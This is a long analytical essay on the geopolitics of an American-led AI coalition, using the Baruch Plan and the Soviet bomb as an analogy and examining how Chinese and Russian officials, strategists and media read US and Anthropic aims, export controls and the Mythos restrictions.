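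The riskiest Soviet action was the Berlin blockade. From June 1948 to May 1949, Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, and the Western powers supplied it by air. Holloway sees this as Stalin raising tension to prove that nobody could intimidate him, while taking care to avoid war. The blockade backfired by helping to bring about NATO, the Western military alliance, in April 1949. It had other causes, including a quarrel over Germany's currency and future, so the American nuclear monopoly does not fully explain it. But a government afraid of looking weak may take risks that a more secure one would avoid.

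### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to the creation of a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The American proposal began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. A group of experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of the report. They thought inspectors alone could never catch every cheat, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant in national hands would then be an obvious violation. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed.

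Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed to the commission, toughened the scheme and presented it on 14 June 1946. The Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) has four main parts.

- **Ownership.** An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security. It alone could do research on atomic explosives. Countries could use atomic energy for medicine, research and some power production under licence.
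- **Inspection.** The authority's staff would have free access to look for secret work. One of their first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits.
- **Punishment.** Violators would face swift and certain penalties, and no great power could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect itself. Baruch argued that a state which seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year.
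- **Sequence.** The system would come into force in stages. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its knowledge of how to make them only once the controls and penalties were working.

Baruch defended this order by saying that a country giving up "winning weapons" needed "more than words to reassure it". He added that the United States would carry out its commitments subject to its constitutional processes, which meant that Congress could still obstruct them. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme with little more than American promises to rely on.

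Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order five days later. He proposed a convention under which states would promise never to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months. That evening the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) cabled home that Gromyko wanted a committee to work out policing and sanctions later. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The Dutch delegate answered with a list of earlier weapons bans that states had broken, according to *Soviet’s Proposal*, a newspaper report from that July in Papers Past.

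### Why each side saw a trap

The early stages of the Baruch Plan looked one-sided to Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe call the arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could learn where Soviet uranium and laboratories were, break off the process and still have all their bombs. Those locations would also have helped the Americans choose bombing targets. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, likewise said that the Soviet Union had two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Moscow also could not expect to win votes in an international authority, since Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had all backed Baruch on the day Gromyko spoke.

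Washington saw Gromyko's plan as giving up its main counterweight to the Soviet army in exchange for a promise that nobody could check. This suspicion was well founded, since Stalin's government ordered a plutonium bomb only two days after Gromyko proposed outlawing such weapons.

Soviet suspicion was also well founded. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. American factories kept producing bombs throughout the talks.

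Baruch put much of his effort into the veto issue, which probably mattered least. Critics including Dean Acheson, one of the two men the original report was named after, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond only by threatening war, and a veto would not stop them. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

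Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, from the Wilson Center, uses cables between Stalin and Molotov to trace a small shift in the Soviet position. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser complained that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Within weeks Stalin said publicly that strict international control was necessary, and he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. But he wanted them within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

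On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In June 1947 Soviet diplomats offered periodic inspection of declared plants, but by then neither side expected a deal.

### Could any offer have succeeded?

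Historians disagree about how much the plan's terms mattered. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what writers on AI have taken from the episode, reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They infer that a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This suggests that a more balanced offer might have done better.

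Holloway began his research sympathetic to Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who in 1944 had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb and start planning for international control. But he came to doubt that Stalin would ever have seen the bomb as a common danger. Forty years after the talks, Gromyko wrote that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Holloway still thinks Truman should have spoken openly to Stalin about the bomb at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, which might have left less bitterness, but he admits that Stalin might have taken this as a threat.

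Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough. They doubt that any inspection system could have satisfied the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival. Success would have required something drastic, such as Stalin's death in 1945, or rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces.

The timing supports the pessimists. Stalin started the crash programme ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so the plan's defects cannot have caused it. But the evidence is limited, because Gromyko was recalling events from long before and historians know less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Stalin also never had to respond to a generous offer. He would probably have refused one, but his shift on inspection in late 1946 suggests that refusing had disadvantages, and a fairer plan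 might have increased them.

### Preventive war

The United States had the clearer motive for a preventive attack because it expected to lose its monopoly. Early in 1946 Groves wrote that a truly realistic government would destroy an untrustworthy country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times in the late 1940s that the West should threaten war to make Moscow accept international control. Some of the most public calls came after the Soviet test. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, suggested that Americans should be willing to start a war to secure peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. A few days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants within a week.

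Such an attack would probably have failed. In May 1949 a committee of senior American officers studied a planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. In Powell's model, this means the United States had little chance of an easy victory, so fighting was worth less than waiting.

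Most officials also saw no need to hurry. They believed that the monopoly would last for many years and that the United States could stay ahead in any arms race. Groves compared American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to an oxcart. The officials were badly wrong, but their mistake may have made war less likely, because they did not see how soon the balance would shift. The public was also tired of war, and in a September 1950 broadcast Truman rejected preventive war as a weapon of dictators. How much moral objections mattered is hard to tell, since the military case for preventive war was so weak.

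By the time Stalin grasped how much the bomb mattered, the United States had already built and used it, so the Soviet Union never had the choice of trying to prevent it. A rival watching the coalition build towards superintelligence would see it coming while there was still time to interfere. The peace of 1945–1949 is therefore poor evidence against Katzke and Futerman's warning that a race to superintelligence could provoke an attack.

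### Where the analogy to AI holds and where it fails

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear policy a satisfactory template for controlling military AI. For the politics of bargaining between a leader and an outsider, that is mostly right. Any agreement would have to take effect in stages, and whoever moved first would be exposed until the other side followed. In Amodei's plan the adversaries give up competing and then share the benefits, which is close to Baruch's order. (His chosen precedent, Atoms for Peace, dates from 1953, when both sides already had the bomb.)

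Inspection raises the same problem it did in 1946, because access that would reassure one government could expose the other's secrets or help an attacker choose targets. A leader's promises are no easier to trust, since an American president still cannot bind Congress or a successor.

The technology is much less similar. Governments built the first bombs and owned the factories, so Baruch could at least offer to hand them over. Private companies develop most advanced AI, and they would probably keep advancing the science whatever governments agreed.

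Civilian uses make the problem even harder. The authority Baruch proposed would have taken over the dangerous activities and left most of the others to national governments and industry. Even that division depended partly on the mistaken hope that chemists could treat reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. AI is already a major part of the world economy, and its civilian and military uses are much harder to separate than those of atomic energy.

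The Soviet test of August 1949 clearly marked the end of the American nuclear monopoly, and American aircraft soon detected radioactive debris from it. By contrast, no single test would prove that a country had AGI. More nuclear weapons also add less to a country's security once it can retaliate after any attack, so the Soviet Union eventually reached a point where it had enough. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point for AI, so a rival that caught up with the coalition could fall behind again.

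China and Russia also start from a much stronger position than Stalin, who resisted American pressure when he had no means of destroying an American city. They already have nuclear weapons, so a lead in AI should be even less effective at forcing concessions from them, at least while they trust their own deterrents.

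## How China reads American and allied aims

China is the coalition's main target, and its response will depend partly on what its leaders think the coalition is trying to do. In Powell's model, a state starts a preventive war only if it expects to lose a great deal by waiting. For China's leaders to expect such a loss from AI, they would have to believe that the United States wants to dominate, that AI could let it do so, and that it would then use that dominance to coerce China. Chinese commentators often say that the United States wants to dominate, but a person can believe that without believing the other two claims.

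### What officials say in public

Chinese leaders usually criticise American AI policy without naming the United States. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI organisation, hoping to keep AI from belonging to just a few countries or companies, according to The Star's *China warns of AI ‘monopoly’ as US effort quickens* (2025). A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026). He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is Beijing's usual complaint about export controls, and warned against "new historical injustice", a phrase likely to appeal to former colonies.

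The foreign ministry is blunter when it responds to particular events. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports that in April 2026, after Washington accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property, a spokesman demanded that the United States stop its coercion over technology. In June another spokesperson, Mao Ning, stated the general principle in the headline of Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). By August the ministry was also objecting to American pressure on other countries to take sides, as Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026) reported.

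On 16 November, the day after the United States and nine partners signed their AI pact in San Francisco, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning whether it would affect the coming meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump. She said nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive "small circles", according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). About the meeting, she said only that the two sides were in touch.

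"Small circles" belongs to an older line of criticism. American officials under President Biden described their technology controls as a "small yard, high fence", meaning they would guard a few sensitive technologies strictly. Chinese officials and newspapers have attacked the phrase ever since. The South China Morning Post reported on a commentary in a Communist Party newspaper that extended the attack to AI and warned of an "AI Iron Curtain" and rival spheres of influence.

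These statements are good evidence of what Beijing wants other governments to hear, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders fear. They also limit what Chinese scholars and journalists can safely write. Beijing does not claim in any of them that the United States could use AI to defeat China.

Some of this language is also diplomatic positioning. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, Johanna Costigan observes that Xi's speech was addressed to developing countries that have no leading AI laboratories and worry about exclusion, not to Washington. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, sees the new World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to compete with the United States over the rules for AI and to get those countries to use Chinese systems. A government with those aims would complain about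 monopoly whether or not it was frightened. Like Stalin when he called for a nuclear ban, China gives up little by asking the leader to share. Its complaint may still be sincere, since the coalition does propose to exclude China.

### What military writers tell each other

Chinese officers and engineers have less reason to please foreigners when they write for their own journals. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), a study from Lancaster University, examines 140 of their articles from 1988 to 2022, totaling more than 800,000 characters. The sample contains every article in CNKI, China's largest academic database, with both "intelligent" and "military" in its Chinese title. Most of the writers worked at military institutes, universities or companies. The study combines a reading of each article with software that counted words and recorded which appeared next to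 each other.

The earliest article, from 1988, discussed software to help commanders make decisions. Its author noted rapid American progress and thought China should have "some sense of urgency". Few others wrote about the subject until 2015, when interest began to grow quickly.

The study connects this growth to two events. In late 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the Third Offset, a strategy for using new technology to keep American forces ahead. Many Chinese strategists concluded that the United States meant to use AI to preserve its advantage over China and Russia. Then, in early 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo was a civilian project, but the most cited and downloaded article in the sample is about how it worked and how armies could use the same methods.

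Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University, the Chinese military's highest academy, co-wrote that article. In another article he argued that an army can catch up in mechanisation by buying new equipment, and in information technology by investing for long enough. He thought AI was different because a war might come before an army that had fallen behind could catch up: "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up".

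Chinese strategists also admired the United States and copied it. Many of them took two White House reports on AI, published in 2016, as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. China's government issued its own national AI plan in July 2017, and some foreign analysts noticed that it closely resembled the American documents.

Of the 140 articles, 90 (about 64%) mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. From 2016, many articles examined how foreign militaries use AI, though the study gives no percentage. The study concludes that American success has become "a primary source of anxiety" among Chinese strategists, who mostly wanted to narrow the gap with the United States and said much less about overtaking it.

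The word counts measure how much attention the writers paid to the United States, not how afraid they were. The finding about anxiety depends on how the articles were interpreted, and the study does not report how many expressed it. An engineer who says China is falling behind is also making a case for a bigger budget. Searching for those two words in titles also tends to find people who already think military AI is important. Only a few writers were cautious, such as Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The timing is suggestive at best, because interest in AI was rising all over the world after 2015.

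The study stresses that these public articles do not represent the military's official position. But the same worry appears over several years in technical journals that few foreigners read, so it is hard to dismiss as propaganda.

### Fears about retaliation

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020, by similar kinds of writers, for their views on how AI would affect strategic stability. Strategic stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first because the other could still retaliate. The writers generally expected AI to weaken it by making miscalculation and escalation more likely and retaliation harder.

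The writers feared that AI could help American missiles get through Chinese air defences, and they often cited a new anti-ship missile as an example. They also feared that software that finds and exploits flaws in networks could disable China's command systems, and that tools that speed up American decisions could leave Chinese commanders too little time to respond. An attack that combined these advantages, they feared, might leave China unable to hit back.

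CSET also found that the writers tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared their discussions to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Chinese leaders who take advice from such experts may not share Fearon's confidence in nuclear deterrence.

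The Chinese writers often used the gap with the United States to justify more spending on military AI. CSET therefore advises Washington to avoid racing and to think carefully before building systems such as automatic trackers of China's mobile missile launchers. It also recommends keeping advanced chips from the Chinese military, but this would preserve the American advantage that worries the writers. CSET admits that nobody knows whether China would respond to American restraint with restraint of its own.

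In January 2025, Hu Xiaofeng and Rong Ming, his colleague at the National Defence University, published "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper. They argue that AGI could reduce miscalculation by improving intelligence, but could also make leaders overconfident. They expect it to favour attack over defence, making a first strike the best defence. This would create new security dilemmas and make war more likely. They also think a much weaker side might have no chance to act, and they urge China to prepare for a surprise attack by an enemy with AGI.

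This is very close to the reasoning that worries Katzke and Futerman. Hu is influential and designed the Chinese military's first large computer wargaming system. But the article raises more questions than it answers, and it does not accuse the United States of seeking dominance. It expresses doubt that AGI would be an ultimate deterrent, partly because commanders would hesitate to let it fire weapons, and insists that people must stay in control. It appeared on an inside page, and military writing over the next year or so concentrated on practical matters such as buying AI systems and connecting them to existing equipment. The article shows that senior military thinkers have considered the idea, but it does not show whether China has an AGI programme.

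### What has changed since 2022

CSET's articles stop in 2020 and the Lancaster sample stops in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) argues that the chatbot's success created a new kind of fear in China. Officials worried about falling behind, but they also saw a threat to the Communist Party's ideology and its hold on power. They responded by regulating generative AI. An American lead could therefore alarm the party even if it never affected the military balance.

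Export controls have also become a more immediate grievance. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes conversations at the Shanghai conference in which Chinese participants complained more about the controls than about tariffs. They also complained about the US entity list, which restricts American sales to named foreign organisations, and removal from it was the goodwill gesture they requested most often. Several said that a shortage of compute leaves Chinese laboratories with less of it for safety testing, which is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's case for the controls. But the report also notes that Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, so they might not use extra compute for it.

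Since 2022, Chinese models have come much closer to American ones, which could make Chinese strategists more confident. American companies and officials have also become more open about wanting to stay ahead, which could make those strategists more suspicious. Articles from before 2023 cannot show which effect is stronger.

### Why American companies look like arms of the state

Chinese readers have reasons to connect Anthropic with the US government, even though it is a private company that has had serious disputes with that government. Anthropic lobbies for tighter export controls, its chief executive calls for a coalition against autocracies, and Washington has shown that it can decide which foreigners use the company's models.

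Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, gives a careful version of this reading. Yao and Guo interpret Amodei's June essay as an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration by tying the company's interests to national strategy. They point out that he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use, which would leave the United States free to use them against other countries. They also see commercial motives, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and the safety tests it wants to make compulsory would cost smaller competitors more.

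The day after the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models. Yao and Guo conclude that a national strategy can harm a company that ties itself to it. In their account, Anthropic seeks the government's favor but neither controls it nor simply obeys it.

Chinese state media more often accuse Anthropic of protecting its business. Science and Technology Daily published *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) after the company's May policy paper. In September, Amodei published another essay on the dangers of a Chinese lead, and People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an expert who called such rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless".

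Few of these critics seem to consider that Amodei might mean what he says. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes explaining Amodei's views to a well-travelled Chinese acquaintance who works closely with AI researchers. The man was baffled that a belief in democracy could fully explain them. Zhang writes that political analysts in Beijing study American balance sheets and polls for evidence of a coordinated plot against China, a habit she traces to the Maoist decades. As a result, they often miss the sincere beliefs and the infighting behind American policy. If she is right, they will probably see an American promise of restraint as a tactic too.

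Chinese engineers used to feel closer to their American counterparts, and some are now furious. In a widely shared September blog post, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, compared Anthropic permanently controlling the best AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but reports that readers in Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported Liu. Liu's main fear is that a few companies will hold the best AI while everyone else makes do with weaker systems. This differs from the fear that Washington will use AI against China, although Anthropic is the villain in both.

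### Reactions to the Mythos restrictions

The restrictions on Claude Mythos in 2026 gave Chinese observers an actual case of exclusion to argue about. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it said Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws. It limited access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. Institutions in about 15 countries eventually took part, according to Fortune (2026). Chinese companies did not, though Anthropic had never officially offered its models in China.

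Many early reactions in China were fairly respectful. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a set of translations, describes the mood in the technology press as "slightly-grudging esteem". One outlet defended the decision to hold the model back, and an anonymous security researcher thought it sensible to let large companies fix their systems first. A writer for Founder Park, which covers start-ups, was more cynical and imagined Anthropic selling protection to companies that shared its values. The same writer warned that if American companies no longer released their best models, Chinese laboratories could not copy those models or study how they worked, and might stop catching up.

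China-based analysts at the consultancy IDC made the most detailed case that Glasswing endangers China. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same open-source software as their Western counterparts. When Mythos finds a flaw in that software, Glasswing partners can repair their systems, while Chinese companies stay exposed until they discover the flaw themselves. This is a security dilemma, since a programme to defend American networks leaves Chinese ones relatively more vulnerable. The argument overstates the danger from flaws in open-source software, because anyone can install a fix once developers publish it. But partners may know about a flaw for some time before then, and Chinese companies cannot use Mythos to check their own private code.

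The US government's order in June went much further than Anthropic's own limits. It covered all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States, so Anthropic suspended the models for everyone. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that month and said China needed an equivalent (OODA Loop, *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*). He was also promoting his company's own product, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026). Lo (2026) saw an opportunity for China, arguing in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that the order would draw the rest of the world's attention to Chinese open models.

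In August, Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing privately feared that the United States could use models like Mythos as offensive weapons, and wondered why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this anxiety with a year of confident public talk about open AI. According to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, officials were also considering a list of countermeasures, although they wanted a fairly friendly mood before Xi's planned visit to the United States in September.

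Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and may have spoken to gain leverage before the summit. Even so, the report is some of the best available evidence of official fear, because the officials were worried about what a particular model could do. The fear also had some basis, since Anthropic itself held Mythos back because of the model's hacking ability.

### Why the loudest voices are a poor guide

In September, Victor Gao, vice-president of a think tank called the Centre for China and Globalisation, told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) presented this as a warning from China, but Gao does not speak for the government.

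In *What the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy Reveals*, Li (2026) explains why such remarks spread so widely. He examined, for the China Institute at SOAS, a London university, how Chinese experts responded to the American security strategy of December 2025. Their commentary appeared within hours. Experts competed for attention with surprising claims, vivid analogies and invented schools of interpretation, and some had AI write their first drafts. They had to stay roughly in line with official views, but a bold or alarming interpretation within those limits could win them readers, a mention in official media or an invitation to a closed seminar. Slower, more careful analysis often appeared after opinions had formed.

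Experts' readings also vary with their employer. Li found that analysts close to the trade and diplomatic ministries looked for deals, while those in military and security institutions paid more attention to alliances, force posture and technology controls. The Lancaster and CSET samples come largely from the military side, so they probably make Chinese opinion as a whole look more worried about American power than it is. Li studied responses to a general strategy document, not one about AI, but the same incentives would apply to analysts reading an essay by Amodei. Li also warns that constantly rewarding alarming forecasts may gradually make the whole debate more pessimistic, and officials follow that debate too.

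Less prominent statements can be more informative. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese experts have considerable freedom to speak on questions the leadership has not settled. Many of them discuss the dangers of AI in Chinese, at events for Chinese audiences, so they are probably not trying to mislead foreigners.

### Dominance, decisive AI and coercion

The belief that the United States wants to dominate AI is widespread in China. Diplomats, military writers and engineers all express some form of it, and American advocates of the coalition have made many statements they can quote. Moderate scholars also accept a version of it. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, writes that the United States is speeding up its military use of AI to preserve its advantages on future battlefields. Chinese observers disagree more about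 the motive, which some see as national strategy, others as profit, and others as hostility to China.

They also disagree about whether AI could give one country lasting dominance. Hu's warning that China might never catch up comes close to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, and the Founder Park writer feared something similar in business. Li and Du thought their colleagues were exaggerating what AI could do for an army. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects AGI around 2045, which would give China nearly two decades to respond. In his Shanghai speech, Xi called AI a new engine of economic growth and insisted on keeping it under human control, but he did not suggest that the country leading in AI would rule the others. He may think so privately, but he would have little reason to say it at a conference on cooperation.

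Many Chinese officials and companies think the United States is already coercing China through export controls and the entity list. Fewer sources describe a future in which superior AI lets Washington dictate terms. Wang Li, an engineer at a state defence company whose article is in the Lancaster sample, wrote in 2017 that "being backward means being under the control of others". The writers in CSET's sample feared that China might lose its ability to retaliate, which would make such control possible.

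Other scholars treat the danger as shared by both countries. A paper from Tsinghua University argues that AI is "not only a competitive technology", because accidents and misuse in one country can spread to others. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, from Fudan, recommends that China strengthen its forces for AI-enabled war and also work with the United States on a code of conduct. A government sure it was about to lose its independence would probably see little use in such a code.

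## How Russia reads the coalition and what it could do

Unlike China, Russia cannot respond to the coalition by trying to overtake it, at least for now, because it has very little compute and no frontier AI laboratory. But it has about as many nuclear weapons as the United States. Given this position, Russia might care less than China about who wins the race, or it might be the state most tempted to disrupt it.

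### From "ruler of the world" to the off switch

In September 2017 President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Invading Ukraine has upended Russia's A.I. ambitions* (Vanian, 2022) contrasts that remark with the country's later troubles. Putin also told the students that nobody should have a monopoly on AI, and that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge, as it did with nuclear technology. Seven years later, Amodei made much the same offer on behalf of the democracies.

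After ChatGPT appeared, Putin talked less about leading in AI and more about keeping foreign systems out. In November 2023 he called the dominance of foreign AI in Russia unacceptable (GZERO Media, *Putin takes aim at West's AI monopoly*). In the same speech he described Western models as "xenophobic" and said they were cancelling Russian culture (Meduza, *‘Cancellation in the digital space’*, 2023). Two years later he said that such models could shape the "semantic space of entire countries", and that for Russia, having its own models was a matter of "state, technological, and, I would say, value-based sovereignty" (TASS, *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*). *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reported that he wanted only Russian models used for national security and intelligence work.

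Putin explained the fear most clearly in his speech of 26 November 2026. Russia must not end up in a situation where someone abroad presses a button "and everything stops working", he said, according to Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026). He thought it just as dangerous that foreigners might secretly use the software for their own ends. He recalled that Russia's "partners" had simply left, meaning the Western companies that pulled out after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A more recent example came in June, when Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, including users in allied countries.

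News reports differ on whether Putin still believes what he said in 2017. The Russian site Infox, in *Страна-лидер в ИИ* (2026), presented the November speech as repeating the old warning. Anadolu Ajansı's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*, a longer account from Turkey's state news agency, says he recalled the remark and then added that things had changed completely, because owning the most advanced AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. The second version fits better with the rest of the speech, which was mostly about getting Russians to use AI, and the view it attributes to Putin is convenient for the leader of a country that is far behind.

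Some people around him still expect AI to decide who holds power. Alexander Vedyakhin, second in command at the state-owned bank Sberbank, compared the influence of countries with their own AI to that of nuclear powers, according to AllMind's *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners*. He counted Russia among seven countries with their own AI. Sberbank builds one of Russia's two main families of models, so he was also promoting his bank's product.

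A government that fears being cut off from foreign AI can protect itself by building a substitute, even a mediocre one, but a government that fears conquest would have to consider stopping the other side's project. In public, Putin mostly expresses the fear of being cut off, though the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026 may have strengthened the fear of conquest. Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin* (2026) reports that strikes relying heavily on AI killed up to 17 senior Iranian officials in the first days of the war. Some Ukrainian sources it cites thought this use of AI had prompted a long shutdown of Moscow's mobile internet that March, but the link is a guess, since the Kremlin cited only "security".

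### Russia's position in numbers

The internet company Yandex has three supercomputers with just under 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips in total, according to specifications it published in 2021. The newer H100, the usual unit for comparing compute, is about three times as fast, so they equal roughly 1,200 H100s. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the world was running the equivalent of 16 million H100s at the end of 2025. Yandex's machines, which include the most powerful one Russia has disclosed, came to less than 0.01% of that.

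Smuggled servers have probably added more. Novaya Gazeta estimated that thousands reached Russia in 2024 but only dozens in 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*. A typical server holds eight chips, so even 10,000 servers full of H100s would have given Russia only half a percent of the world's compute.

Russia's recorded imports of AI chips also fell, and in 2024 they were 84% lower than before the war, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of trade data quoted on the blog Climateer Invest (2025). Russian factories cannot fill the gap. Huxiu's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says they mass-produce chips at 90 to 180 nanometres (smaller numbers mean denser and more efficient chips). Russia hopes to reach 28 nanometres by 2030, but the best AI chips are already at about 3.

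In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Yandex and Sberbank. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reported that all three Yandex supercomputers went out of service. Specialists explained that the cooling systems draw in outside air, so soot from a fire can short-circuit machines that the flames never reach. They thought replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. The sites held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By mid-November most services were back, though full repairs could take up to six months.

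Russia has its own widely used AI models. Yandex's browser, which includes its AI assistant, has 71 million monthly users. The models' quality is harder to judge. Vedyakhin claimed that one version of Sberbank's GigaChat matched a recent ChatGPT, but a government-backed centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics estimated in December 2025 that Russia was three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. By September 2026, Sberbank and Yandex had both acknowledged a lag, according to BFM's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли* (2026).

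Russia is also short of money and skilled workers for AI. Its market for AI software was worth 25 billion roubles ($318 million) in 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. Putin wants AI to add more than 11 trillion roubles to the economy by 2030. Russian officials say in To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy* that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and have not come back, and the labour ministry expects a shortage of more than 400,000 by 2030.

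### Borrowing models and chips

Russia's cheapest option is to build on models that foreign companies give away. T-Bank, a large Russian online bank, trains its models on top of Alibaba's Qwen and says this saves up to 90% of the cost of starting from scratch, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. This approach needs only modest compute, but it depends on those companies continuing to publish good models, and Russia will always be working from what they release.

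Building on Chinese models also fits poorly with the Kremlin's idea of sovereignty. Putin argues that a model carries the values of the people who trained it, which would mean that a Russian model with a Chinese base carries Chinese values. In April 2026 he told ministers that Russia needed its own language models for defence but should also make good use of shared open code (TASS's *Russia needs to develop its own LLMs to guarantee its progress*). The oil company Rosneft has called a requirement for all-Russian development and training technically unfeasible. Meanwhile, the government's campaign against foreign internet traffic makes it harder for Russian developers to reach the sites where open models are published.

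Closer alignment with China might provide Russia with chips. China and Hong Kong supplied 22% of Russia's imports of advanced processors in 2021 and 92% in 2024. But when German Gref, the head of Sberbank, went to China in May 2026 to ask for the most modern Chinese chips, he came back with nothing, according to a Reuters source cited in Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026). The reasons are not public, but an obvious possibility is that Chinese companies do not have enough of these chips themselves.

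Kazakhstan may be more useful to Russia, although it belongs to Pax Silica. One of its companies has ordered Nvidia's advanced B300 chips for a $2 billion computing centre. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026) reported that President Tokayev told Putin in November that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market. Pressorg24's *Казахстан усиливает сотрудничество в сфере ИИ с Россией* (2026) reported that a new Russian decree lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services approve. Nobody has shown that Russian developers are using the new chips, and Kazakhstan would risk its own supply by letting them. But the coalition's ability to limit Russia's access to advanced chips depends partly on Kazakhstan, which has close ties to Moscow.

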